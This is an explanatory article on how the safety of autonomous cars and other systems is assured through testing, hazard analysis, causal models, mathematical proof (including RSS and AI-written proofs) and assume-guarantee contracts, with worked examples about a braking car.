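Neither method gives a developer an estimate of how often the finished car will crash. Experts mostly recommend testing for the system as a whole. *System-level verification*, guidance from the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, says that engineers would "predominantly" use real or simulated tests to show that an autonomous system meets its safety requirements. It lists formal verification (mathematical proof) as an alternative and adds that engineers still need guidance on how to use it. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) says that assuring machine learning will require statistical arguments about how often the system still fails, partly because nobody has good enough models of its surroundings. These sources are evidence of what specialists consider normal or necessary, but they do not measure how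 companies divide their effort.

Several reasons are in circulation, and some of them support testing much better than others.

Nobody can fully specify what the car should do. This undermines the first of the 4+1 principles, which calls for requirements that address the specific ways software can contribute to a hazard. But testers need requirements too. In the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton, then director of vehicle systems safety at Bosch, lists the lack of a detailed specification among the problems of testing, because without one it is unclear what counts as a pass. Developers who count crashes on the road can manage with a thin specification because a crash is an obvious failure, but they need a more detailed one to test whether the car merged considerately.

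The claim is also too broad. Sifakis and Harel think that short-term goals such as avoiding collisions can usually be stated precisely, and they cite researchers who have used formal logic to write traffic rules for motorways and uncontrolled junctions.

**Intent gets lost between the goal and the written requirements.** This is the semantic gap, and it violates the second principle. The braking requirement has this gap if the team divides it among the elements using only dry-road figures and never writes that condition down. The car can then hit the crate in the rain even though perception, planning and the brakes all passed their tests. The goal was to stop short of obstacles, but the requirements covered this only on a dry road.

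*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the term slightly more broadly, to mean the difference between the functions a system implicitly should have and those it does have. It notes that this gap becomes particularly visible in deployment. Automated vehicles in the United States have got stuck in unfinished concrete, hit a pedestrian in a complex situation and failed to clear the way for emergency vehicles. Developers usually respond by adding a function for the case they missed, but the paper warns that these additions make the car increasingly complex and less flexible in the next unusual case.

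Road tests can reveal a semantic gap that tests against the written requirements miss, because those tests are based on the same flawed text. An STPA team that asked when a brake command comes too late would also have a fair chance of thinking of a wet road. So the gap is as good a reason to do hazard analysis first as it is to validate the car in real conditions.

**A learned component has no design to analyse.** An engineer can list the valves and seals in a brake circuit from its design, but a trained network contains millions of numbers, and nobody can identify the ones that will make it miss a crate at dusk. The branch of the fault tree therefore stops at "the network misses the crate", and only tests can supply the probability. This makes it hard to verify that the component meets its requirements, as the third principle demands, and harder still to find hazards introduced by training,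 which the fourth principle covers.

This is a good reason to test the component, but not to stop analysing the system around it. The table of unsafe brake commands above uses no information about the inside of the perception network. An end-to-end model makes the analysis considerably harder because, although analysts can still examine the brake commands, there may be no list of objects to show how the car represented its surroundings.

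**The surroundings are open-ended.** *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) defines an open context as an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time, because it is too complex, too unpredictable or still changing. The fourth principle requires engineers to find hazards that no requirement covered, and in an open context there is no clear point at which to stop looking. Sifakis and Harel object that risk analysis works case by case, needs expert judgement and can't be fully automated. They point to a transport department's list of 37 types of failure for light vehicles, many of which are hard to analyse because they result from chance events or from what people and animals do. They also cite a study with 176 types of hazard.

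The count of 176 hazards is weaker evidence than it seems, because it may partly reflect the level of detail chosen for the list. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to write no more than about seven to ten hazards for a whole system and to refine them later. The main difficulty is the number of ways conditions can combine. Twenty conditions that are each either present or absent, such as rain, glare, worn tyres or a hidden junction, have more than a million possible combinations.

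Testing on public roads has an advantage here because the car encounters situations that nobody had to list first. Scenario tests lack this advantage, since somebody has to write each scenario. Burton makes much the same distinction in his post for the Assuring Autonomy International Programme. He says analysis and simulation are good for rare or dangerous cases that engineers already know about, but provide weaker evidence about unknown triggering conditions, so developers will always need some tests with real vehicles.

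**Safety models need review after software updates.** Under the "+1" principle, confidence should be in proportion to risk, and every software change reduces that confidence. This applies at least as strongly to road tests, since miles driven with the old software don't automatically count for the new version. More of a hazard analysis may remain valid after an update. If a developer retrains the perception network without changing what it sends to planning, the table of unsafe brake commands stays the same, and only the explanations of how those commands could arise need review.

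Cost favours testing, because a company can rerun thousands of simulated scenarios overnight, while a new hazard analysis takes the time of scarce experts. That could change if software does more of the analysis. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* already tried ChatGPT on STPA in 2023, when language models were far weaker than they are now.

### The case for testing the whole

Sifakis and Harel go beyond these practical reasons and argue that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate a complete autonomous system, whether its developers built it from explicit models, trained it on data or did both.

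Sifakis and Harel start from how autonomous agents interact. They think it is infeasible to prove how traffic as a whole behaves, because the number of vehicles and the set of vehicles that affect one another constantly change. Checking each vehicle separately isn't enough either, because four cars that all obey the right-of-way rule can arrive at a four-way stop together and wait for each other forever. Engineers who can neither prove the behaviour of the whole system nor foresee all its hazards have to test it by running it and observing what happens.

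Sifakis and Harel also say that testing as developers now practise it isn't good enough. For ordinary software, testers can measure coverage as the share of the code that the tests have run. There is no equivalent measure for traffic, because nobody has a complete set of requirements or scenarios to measure against. Sifakis and Harel reject the idea that a low enough accident rate per simulated mile comes close to guaranteeing safety, since some simulated miles are more informative than others. They say that tests have to be chosen using criteria that come from a model.

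To reduce the number of tests, Sifakis and Harel suggest grouping scenarios that should give the same result and running only one from each group. A tester might group scenarios that differ only in whether a crate is red or blue. That is reasonable if the car's perception ignores colour, but a learned component may respond to it, so the tester needs some account of what affects perception before deciding.

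Burton raises the same difficulty in a 2020 post. He asks how developers could argue that their tests have covered the operational design domain, and calls for a common semantic model, a shared description of driving situations that lets engineers combine simulator results with road recordings. The objection is that a million clean test runs provide little evidence about real driving unless they resemble it in the respects that matter, and that engineers need a model of the surroundings to choose those respects.

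This is a strong objection to relying on simulated or hand-written scenarios. It has less force against ordinary driving by a large fleet, which is a fair sample of the same streets in the same season whether or not anyone has modelled them. The developer needs a model again to apply that record to a different city or season, or to software that drives differently. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, accordingly propose extending conventional safety methods, though they expect their extensions to reduce the gaps in assurance, not close them.

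### Modelling the rain

Burton's co-authors have been developing one such model of the surroundings. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a description of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. Both people and machines can check this description, which combines fixed constraints, probabilities, and arrows that show what causes what.

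Despite the name, this differs from the "world models" that AI developers train to predict what will happen next. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) explains that a predictive model may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, whereas an assurance engineer needs to know how safety changes if visibility gets worse and everything else stays the same.

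A structural causal model of the braking car needs only four variables. Rain reduces friction, and the car usually slows down in it. Friction and speed determine the stopping distance. Each variable has a formula that gives its value from its direct causes, plus a random term for whatever the model leaves out. The formula for stopping distance is the earlier one, 0.5*v* + *v*²/2*a*, where *a* is 6 on a dry road and 3 on a wet one.

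Now suppose the developer has a log of 100 emergency stops.

| Road | Speed | Number of stops | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 20 m/s | 72 | 43 m |
| Dry | 15 m/s | 8 | 26 m |
| Wet | 20 m/s | 4 | 77 m |
| Wet | 15 m/s | 16 | 45 m |

The average stop took 42 metres on dry roads and 51 metres on wet ones, so low friction seems to add only about 10 metres. But the car was mostly going slower when it was wet, which hides much of the effect. The arrows show that speed is the thing to correct for. Of the 100 stops, 76 were at 20 metres per second and 24 at 15, so the analyst applies that same mixture of speeds to both kinds of road:

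- if every road were wet: 0.76 × 77 + 0.24 × 45 ≈ 69 metres
- if every road were dry: 0.76 × 43 + 0.24 × 26 ≈ 39 metres

Low friction really adds about 30 metres. In the notation of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this theory, the first figure is the expected distance given do(wet), where "do" means that somebody sets the road to wet and changes nothing else. A developer who relied on the raw averages might release an update that makes the vehicle drive faster in the rain, expecting it to need only 10 metres more than on a dry road.

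The model can also help close the semantic gap, because each requirement states the conditions under which it applies. If the perception system has a detection range of 50 metres, the formula gives a top speed of just under 16 metres per second on the wet road, and the engineers can record that limit alongside the range. Koopmann and colleagues, who worked out in detail how to use causal models for driving hazards, give a similar example: the car shall not operate when at least 10 millimetres of rain an hour is falling and the temperature is at or below freezing. They prefer such rules to general ones like "always keep five metres from other road users", which would not stop a car from sliding off an icy bend when nobody else is around.

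An analyst can still draw the arrows wrongly, and checking the model against the data may not reveal the mistake. Koopmann and colleagues constructed an example in which an expert's model gives the exact frequency of heavy rain but the wrong causes. They therefore suggest also comparing how strongly the variables influence one another, and treat these measures as guidance for experts rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

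The bigger problem is the size of the causal models. Koopmann and colleagues concede that modelling everything relevant to a hazard leads to "arbitrarily complex causal structures". Their main example covers only reduced friction, yet to estimate its effect an analyst may have to correct for nine variables, including tyre type, tyre pressure, tyre temperature, speed and planned steering. If each variable has three values, there are 19,683 combinations, and the estimate needs data on the ones that matter. Even in the log above, the result for a wet road at full speed comes from only four stops. Recordings from camera drones may contain very little rain. Koopmann and colleagues don't think simulators can fill the gap while the model is still being built, because showing that a simulator is valid remains an open problem.

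To keep their own model manageable, they limit it to a car on a bend or at a junction, with no other vehicle that affects what it does. Other traffic would probably introduce loops, since each driver reacts to the other, and the method doesn't allow loops unless the analyst also models time. A crate in the road is fairly easy to include in this kind of model, but a lorry behind the car is much harder because its driver has to react when the car brakes.

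## Evidence from mathematical proof

A proof can allow for a second driver without predicting exactly how that driver will react. Engineers state the worst the other driver might do, then show that the car avoids a collision as long as the other driver stays within that limit.

### Model, property and derivation

A proof about a system needs a model of the system, a property the system should have, and a derivation of the property from the model.

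A model of a railway divided into sections, for example, could record how many trains are in each section and allow two operations: a train may enter an empty section, and a train may leave a section. To prove that no section ever holds more than one train, an engineer shows that this is true at the start and that neither operation can make it false. Entering raises the count of an empty section from zero to one, and leaving only lowers a count. The property therefore holds after any sequence of moves by any number of trains.

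An invariant is a property that every operation preserves, and a proof obligation is a step that the engineer has to prove. A theorem prover, a program that constructs or checks derivations, can prove many of these obligations automatically, so mistakes in the derivation are rarely the main worry. The weak point in this example is the model, which relies on the signalling system to detect correctly when a section is empty. If a track sensor misses a train, a second train can enter the section even though the proof is correct.

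### Paris metro line 14

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, learned early that testing could miss dangerous faults. When engineers went back to the software of SACEM, a train-control system from 1989, and tried to prove it correct, they found ten unsafe bugs that the usual tests had missed (Dmitrieva, 2014, *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP*).

The developers of the driverless line 14, which opened in October 1998, used proof from the start. They chose the B method, in which engineers write an abstract specification, refine it in steps into a program, and prove that each version is consistent with the one before. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, report more than 110,000 lines of B models, which a tool translated into 86,000 lines of Ada code. The project had 27,800 proof obligations, according to *Formal methods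 scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Software proved all but 8.1% of them automatically. People had to guide the other 2,250 or so, which took 7.1 person-months, or about 15 proofs per working day, excluding the time spent writing the models.

In return, Dmitrieva says, RATP could do without unit and integration tests of this software. It still ran validation tests, including trials on the line. Lecomte and colleagues say that nobody found a bug in those tests or in the two decades of service that followed, but they work for ClearSy, which sells the proof tool, so they are not neutral. ClearSy's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes an RATP manager who was slightly more cautious in 1998, calling the software "almost perfect the first time".

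A metro suits proof much better than a road. Other traffic can't use the tracks, so the model has to represent little more than trains, track sections and signals. The software works with whole numbers, tables and true-or-false values, and its main safety requirements are short. It must keep two trains out of the same section and trigger the emergency brake if a train goes too fast. The developers could also separate the safety-critical functions from the rest. In a later train-control project that Lecomte and colleagues describe, the proof did not cover 110,000 lines of handwritten code for less critical functions.

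RATP also wanted proof and was willing to organise the project around it. In Lecomte and colleagues' experience, companies rarely use such methods unless a standard or a customer requires it, or the methods make some task ten times faster. Bonvoisin (2017) lists the rare skills these methods need as a drawback in *25 years of formal methods at RATP*.

Lecomte and colleagues had not yet met a limit on program size by 2020, when the largest program developed with the B method had more than 300,000 lines of generated Ada. But they warn that proven software isn't enough to make a railway safe, because the computer running the software can fail and the specification for the whole system can be wrong.

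### A safe distance behind another car

Human drivers can't be kept off the roads, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limit what those drivers may do in their model. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules meant as an alternative to judging safety by the number of miles driven. It aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car in the middle lane of a motorway can't stop the cars around it from driving into it. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas, starting with the rule that a car must not hit another from behind.

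For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car before it brakes | 0.5 s |
| a | The most the rear car may accelerate during that time | 2 m/s² |
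| b_min | The least the rear car will then brake | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | The most the front car will brake | 8 m/s² |

In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as the model allows just as the rear car starts to accelerate. During its half-second response time, the rear car travels 10 + 0.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 21²/8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16, or 25 metres. In total, the rear car travels about 40.4 metres farther than the front car, which is a gap of about two seconds at the initial speed of 20 metres per second.

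Comparing the stopping points is enough because the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. After the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a whole journey by induction. The gap must fall below the safe distance before a collision can happen. At that moment the rear car has to start its response, and the formula guarantees that it won't hit the car in front while responding. Either the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops. If it stops, it may not set off until the gap is safe. The same argument then applies each time the gap falls below the safe distance again.

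Sifakis and Harel worried that it would be hard to prove how traffic behaves because the number of vehicles keeps changing. RSS handles this by treating the other cars one at a time. The car works out the acceleration permitted in relation to each of them and obeys the strictest limit. The rules must be chosen carefully so that they don't conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. The proof covers only collisions, so a car that never moves satisfies the rule, and the proof doesn't address the case of four cars waiting for one another at a junction.

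The most questionable number is b_max, because the rear car can't determine how hard the front car can brake. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the safe distance rises to 45.4 metres. If it can stop instantly, for example by hitting a lorry, the distance is 65.4 metres, the same as for a crate lying in the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject such a cautious setting because traffic could not flow normally, and they want regulators to choose reasonable values. The proof doesn't determine how much protection people should have against unusually hard braking.

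### Checking the proof by machine

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Their model repeats a loop in which a controller compares the gap with the safe distance and picks any acceleration the rules allow, and then both cars move according to a differential equation. Because the model leaves the choice of acceleration open, a single proof covers every controller that stays within the limits.

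Proofs show that cars following the rule don't collide, whether one follows the other or they drive towards each other in a single lane. When one follows the other, the invariant is that the point where the rear car could stop never gets ahead of the front car's. The proofs also show that the required distance is as short as it can be, because if the rear car starts any closer, some permitted behaviour ends in a crash.

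Strauss and Mitsch then connected the model to working code. They showed how to prove that a particular controller makes only permitted choices, and that their translation into Python preserves the result, provided that the computer's arithmetic is exact. Their proofs cover motion along the lane, and they left sideways movement to later work. The equations of motion also omit tyre friction, so engineers must represent a wet road by choosing a lower b_min.

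In the model, the controller has the exact position and speed of every car. If perception measures the front car's speed as 21 metres per second when it is actually 20, the formula gives a safe distance of 37.8 metres instead of 40.4, and the proof does not cover a car that keeps to the shorter distance. Engineers can add a margin for measurement errors if they know how large the errors get, but no reasonable margin covers a car that perception fails to report. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors statistically, using recorded drives and separate sensing systems. Strauss and Mitsch use the model to derive a run-time monitor that can raise an alarm when the cars stop behaving as the proof assumes.

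### Bounding the output of a neural network

Proving something about perception itself means proving it about a trained network. Although the network has no design to analyse, it is a formula, so a verifier can take a whole set of inputs and calculate limits on the network's output that hold for all of them.

A toy network shows how. It takes one number x, the brightness of a patch of road, and produces a score y. The car treats the patch as an obstacle if y is above zero. Between input and output are two neurons:

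h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x)

y = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂

An engineer wants to prove that y is above zero for every brightness from 0.4 to 0.6. Over that range each neuron's value lies between 0 and 0.2, so y is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for both neurons reaching 0.2 at once, which no value of x produces. The verifier therefore splits the range at 0.5. In the lower half h₁ is always zero, so y is at least 0.1. In the upper half h₂ is always zero and y is again at least 0.1, which completes the proof for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

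Large networks need many more splits. If 30 neurons could each be either zero or positive, there may be more than a billion combinations to check. Good verifiers avoid most of them by calculating tighter bounds first. For example, α,β-CROWN uses linear functions as bounds, which keep some of the relationships between neurons that the simple ranges above lose.

α,β-CROWN came first among 13 ranked tools in the 2026 neural-network verification competition, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits for one set of problems may add up to no more than six hours. A tool earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a genuine counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Giving up costs nothing.

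The networks vary widely in size. The ACAS Xu networks, developed to help aircraft avoid collisions, are at the small end, with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each. VGG-16, an image classifier, has about 138 million parameters and takes colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 input values. That many parameters would be plenty for a network in a car, but the input is much smaller than a car's. One full high-definition camera frame has about 6.2 million values, and a driverless car combines several cameras with other sensors.

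The properties being proved are further from what a car needs than the network sizes are. In a typical image problem, the tool has to prove that the network's answer stays the same if each pixel of one particular picture changes by no more than a small amount. Such a proof doesn't show that the answer was right, or that the network would recognise the same object from the other side. A developer who proves the property for a thousand pictures has covered only those pictures and slight variations of them, and still faces the question, as with ordinary tests, of how well they represent what the car will meet on the road.

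To prove that perception detects every crate, an engineer would need a mathematical description of every image that contains one. Nobody has such a description, and writing one would probably require solving the recognition problem first. The ACAS Xu networks are easier to specify because their inputs are physical quantities, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. A small planning network that receives a list of objects would have the same advantage.

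Even in a mathematical proof, the model can differ from the real system, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues had to create a separate category for counterexamples that are valid only within a tolerance of 0.0001, because two programs running the same network can disagree about them.

### Proofs written by AI

For conventional software, the main obstacle to mathematical proof used to be the effort required. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

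Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to change this. He argued that it hardly matters if a model writes nonsense, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total length of the proofs as 180 million lines.

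The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, whereas Claude's proofs establish that a program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs apply to 239 specified entry points to the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a model of one type of processor running Linux. They do not establish that the output is correct, so an image library that turned every picture upside down could still pass. Proof now takes less effort, but comparing 123 libraries with 20 person-years cannot show how much less, because the two projects proved such different things.

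Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how AI agents and engineers at Google DeepMind verified the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. They wrote about 1.2 million lines to specify the cryptography and check the reasoning behind it, and another 5.3 million to show that the compiled program matches the specification. The agents flagged 1% of the code for people to review.

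Mathematical proof could benefit plenty of the software in a car, including brake controllers, the conventional parts of planning and any monitor that enforces the RSS distance. It could become a routine check on each update to such software, so that engineers no longer had to treat every changed line as a possible new danger. It wouldn't do the same for a retrained perception network, because there is no specified property to prove.

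### Cheaper proofs and better specifications

A proof that the Airbus software at Warsaw met its specification would have succeeded, because the flawed specification required the software to block the spoilers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think flawed specifications have become the more important problem, because as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty shifts to the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in this claim, but Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, makes the same point about AI verification generally, since somebody first has to set down how the software should behave.

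Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 programs containing 21 known bugs, each of which violated a rule the program was supposed to follow. The model found eight of the bugs when it had to infer the rule from the code and reason informally about whether the code was correct, and all 21 when the researchers also supplied the rule. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of a specification, because naming the broken rule also tells the model where to look.

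Newer models are much better at the inference. In a different method, the models reviewed code without being told the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain part of this improvement, because the later models could recall most of the bugs that were public by 2024. But Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised when the researchers asked about them, while Sonnet 4.5 found none of the nine.

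This is encouraging for rules that are implicit in a program, but much of what a car should do isn't in its code. Reading the code won't show how hard a driver should expect the car in front to brake, or how much delay is acceptable in exchange for a larger gap.

Making proofs easier to produce can still help people notice a bad specification. Engineers can use a prover to check whether the written rules ever permit something they would obviously reject. For the Airbus, they might have checked whether the aircraft could be on the runway with its spoilers blocked, and the prover could have returned the case of a landing on one wheel on a wet surface. When each check took a specialist several weeks, engineers could run only a few. A person or an AI system still has to think of what to check, and hazard analysis helps with that.

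The software that a proof relies on can also be faulty. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes running a verified compression program on many test inputs and finding a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. The program's own logic wasn't at fault, but the proof had assumed the runtime to be correct.

### Guaranteed safe AI

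*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same basic structure for AI systems in general, including very capable ones. A developer would need a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The paper treats each as a matter of degree, so a developer who can't get a full proof might still get a bound on the probability of harm.

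Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as its first director and a budget of £59 million. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses world models and proofs to check what other AI systems may do. The budget covered mathematical tools, training AI to use them, and trials in particular industries.

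Sceptics mainly doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. RSS needs six numbers to model two cars in one lane, and even that model leaves out friction and sensing errors. A general-purpose AI system might write software, advise a government or persuade somebody to do something dangerous, and no equations of motion describe these activities.

Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to predict everything. It can allow a range of behaviour, as RSS does with the front car's brakes, and developers can begin with limited tasks such as balancing an electricity grid. Lecomte and colleagues' work on line 7 of the New York subway offers some support. They decided against modelling the whole signalling system because the model would have been long and complicated and still not detailed enough to settle whether the system was safe. Instead they wrote out the reasoning that makes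 the line safe as separate models, each one or two pages long. But a subway has engineers who know why it is supposed to be safe. Also, the more behaviour a model allows, the less the system can do, and at the extreme a self-driving car would have to treat every other car on the motorway as a stationary obstacle.

A similar objection to the safety specification is that nobody can write down everything that counts as harm. But testers have the same difficulty, and some harms are easy enough to define, such as a grid controller overloading a power line. This reply works well for a system with one job and much less well for a general assistant, whose possible harms depend on what people ask it to do.

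In 2024 it was also reasonable to doubt that anyone could produce proofs on the necessary scale. The proofs of 2026 have largely removed that doubt for software, but they barely address the objections about world models and specifications.

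## Combining proofs about separate elements

Engineers can divide the proof that a car is safe into parts, much as Lecomte and colleagues did for the New York subway. The engineers prove a property of each element, then prove that these properties together imply that the whole car is safe. They usually state each property as a contract.

### Contracts

A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about the element's inputs and surroundings and G is a guarantee. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, treat both as sets of behaviours. A behaviour is one complete course of events, including the weather, the signals between elements and the motion of the car. An element satisfies the contract if every behaviour in A that the element can take part in is also in G. The contract requires nothing outside A, so by convention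 G also contains every behaviour outside A.

One contract refines another if it applies in at least the same conditions and its guarantee is at least as strong. For example, "accurate to 1 metre in any weather" refines "accurate to 2 metres in clear air". A sensor that satisfies the first contract can therefore replace one that satisfies the second.

Two contracts compose into a contract for the combined system:

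G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The symbols ∩, ∪ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The combined system has both guarantees, but its assumption is less obvious. If the assumption were only A₁ ∩ A₂, it would include conditions that one of the system's own elements already guarantees. The second part of the assumption makes these conditions unnecessary. It adds only behaviours that break a guarantee, which elements that satisfy their contracts never produce.

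*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), a machine-checked version of this theory, requires two contracts to use the same variables before they can be composed. The composed contract is useful only if a real environment can satisfy its remaining assumption.

### Two contracts for the braking car

Suppose engineers treat planning and the brakes as a single braking element and write these contracts for the car approaching a crate:

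| | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The air is clear, and a stationary obstacle more than 30 centimetres tall has been in the lane since the car was 50 metres away | From 50 metres, perception reports the obstacle ten times a second, with a distance within 2 metres of the true one |
| Braking | Perception's reports are that accurate, the car is travelling at no more than 20 m/s, and the road is dry | The car stops before it reaches the obstacle |
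| Whole car | The air is clear, the road is dry, the speed is no more than 20 m/s, and the obstacle is as described for perception | The car doesn't hit the obstacle |

The braking element needs 10 metres to respond and another 33.3 metres to stop the car at a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. Its designers add 2 metres for the error in the reported distance and 2 metres because the car moves that far between reports. The total is 47.3 metres, so they make the car brake as soon as the reported distance is 48 metres or less.

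The proof for the whole car starts with any course of events that meets the assumption in the bottom row. Perception's assumption holds, so its reports are accurate to within 2 metres. The speed is low enough and the road is dry, so the braking element's assumption holds too, and the car stops. The assumption for the whole car doesn't need to include accurate reports, because perception guarantees them.

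Now suppose the road is dry but fog increases the distance error to 6 metres. In the worst case, the car is only 40 metres from the crate when planning starts to respond. It travels 10 metres, brakes over the remaining 30 and hits the crate at about 6 metres per second (23 km/h).

Both elements still satisfy their contracts in fog, so an engineer who tested each one against its contract would find nothing wrong. But fog lies outside perception's assumption, so the 2-metre guarantee no longer applies, and neither does the braking guarantee that relied on it. The bottom row lists clear air as a condition for the whole car, so the developer at least knows that somebody has to check for fog. Listing conditions this way would also have exposed the earlier mistake of dividing the braking requirement using only dry-road figures.

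### Rechecking only what changed

Contracts should make proofs about large systems more manageable. If perception, planning and the brakes each have 1,000 possible states, a combined model may have a billion. *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (2014) notes that a combined model can be so much larger than its parts that checking it directly becomes impractical. Checking each element separately involves 1,000 states at a time, plus whatever is needed to represent the assumption about the others.

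The saving depends on keeping that assumption simple. The proof about the braking element uses one fact about perception, the 2-metre error bound, and nothing about how the network works. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) reports that for many systems the assumptions can be exponentially smaller than the full model, but in the worst case they grow until the advantage disappears. According to *Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* (2017), engineers traditionally wrote assumptions by hand, which severely limited the method, and researchers have since tried to generate them automatically.

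A developer can retrain the perception network without redoing the braking proof, as long as the new network satisfies the old contract or one that refines it. A car maker can also give a supplier a contract instead of a design. Incer and colleagues describe an operation called the quotient, which calculates exactly what the missing part has to do from the contract for the whole car and the contract for the existing parts.

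However, someone still has to show that the retrained network satisfies its contract.

### A journey made of three situations

The contracts above cover one car and one crate. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole journey by dividing it into situations. A year earlier, Sifakis and Harel had considered it infeasible to prove how traffic as a whole behaves. The 2024 paper proves that traffic with any number of vehicles stays free of collisions, but under much more favourable conditions than on real roads.

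The car's input at each moment is a driving configuration, which consists of the car's state, the visible obstacles ahead on its route, and the nearest vehicle approaching on each road that meets that route. There are three types of configuration, each with its own driving policy.

In a road configuration, no junction is in view and the car follows the vehicle in front. It must always be able to stop before reaching that vehicle's current position. This is stricter than Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which also counts the distance the vehicle in front needs to brake as available stopping space.

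In a merging configuration the car joins a road or lane where others have priority, and in a crossing configuration it crosses a junction. The policies for both begin with a caution phase. At a give-way sign, for instance, the car approaches slowly enough to stop at the sign, and goes on only when

V·t + B(V) ≤ d

Here *d* is the distance of the approaching vehicle from the point where the routes meet, *V* is the speed limit on its road, *t* is the time the car needs to get clear, and *B*(*V*) is the approaching vehicle's braking distance from speed *V*. With a speed limit of 20 metres per second, a clearing time of four seconds and a braking distance of 33 metres, the approaching vehicle must be at least 113 metres from the meeting point.

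If no vehicle is in view, the car must act as though one were approaching at the speed limit from just out of sight. A car that can see only 100 metres along the main road would therefore wait at this sign indefinitely. At traffic lights, the car must be sure it will enter before the light turns red and leave before the cross traffic gets a green light. At an all-way stop, the vehicle that stopped first goes first. Bozga and Sifakis exclude exact ties but suggest a fixed order of priority to settle them.

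A safe policy for each type is not enough, because the car could enter a new configuration too fast. The proof therefore needs four further conditions:

- Stretches of ordinary road separate the junctions and merging points, so the car deals with one at a time and returns to the road policy in between.
- The farthest point the car can see never moves back towards it, and at the entrance to a junction it can see the whole junction.
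- Speed limits are well separated and never rise on the approach to a junction.
- The autopilot updates its commands often enough. With a minimum speed limit of 5 km/h and braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, it must do so at least every 200 milliseconds.

Under these conditions, each vehicle has a free space, the stretch of its route that it may use next. Bozga and Sifakis prove that if the traffic is in a safe state, no two free spaces overlap and every vehicle can stop within its own. During the next time step each vehicle stays inside its free space, so none collide, and the new state is safe too. This also holds when the policy changes, for example when a give-way sign comes into view. The car can already stop for whatever it was following, which was closer than the sign, so it can stop for the sign too. By induction, the traffic remains safe at every later step if it starts in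 a safe state.

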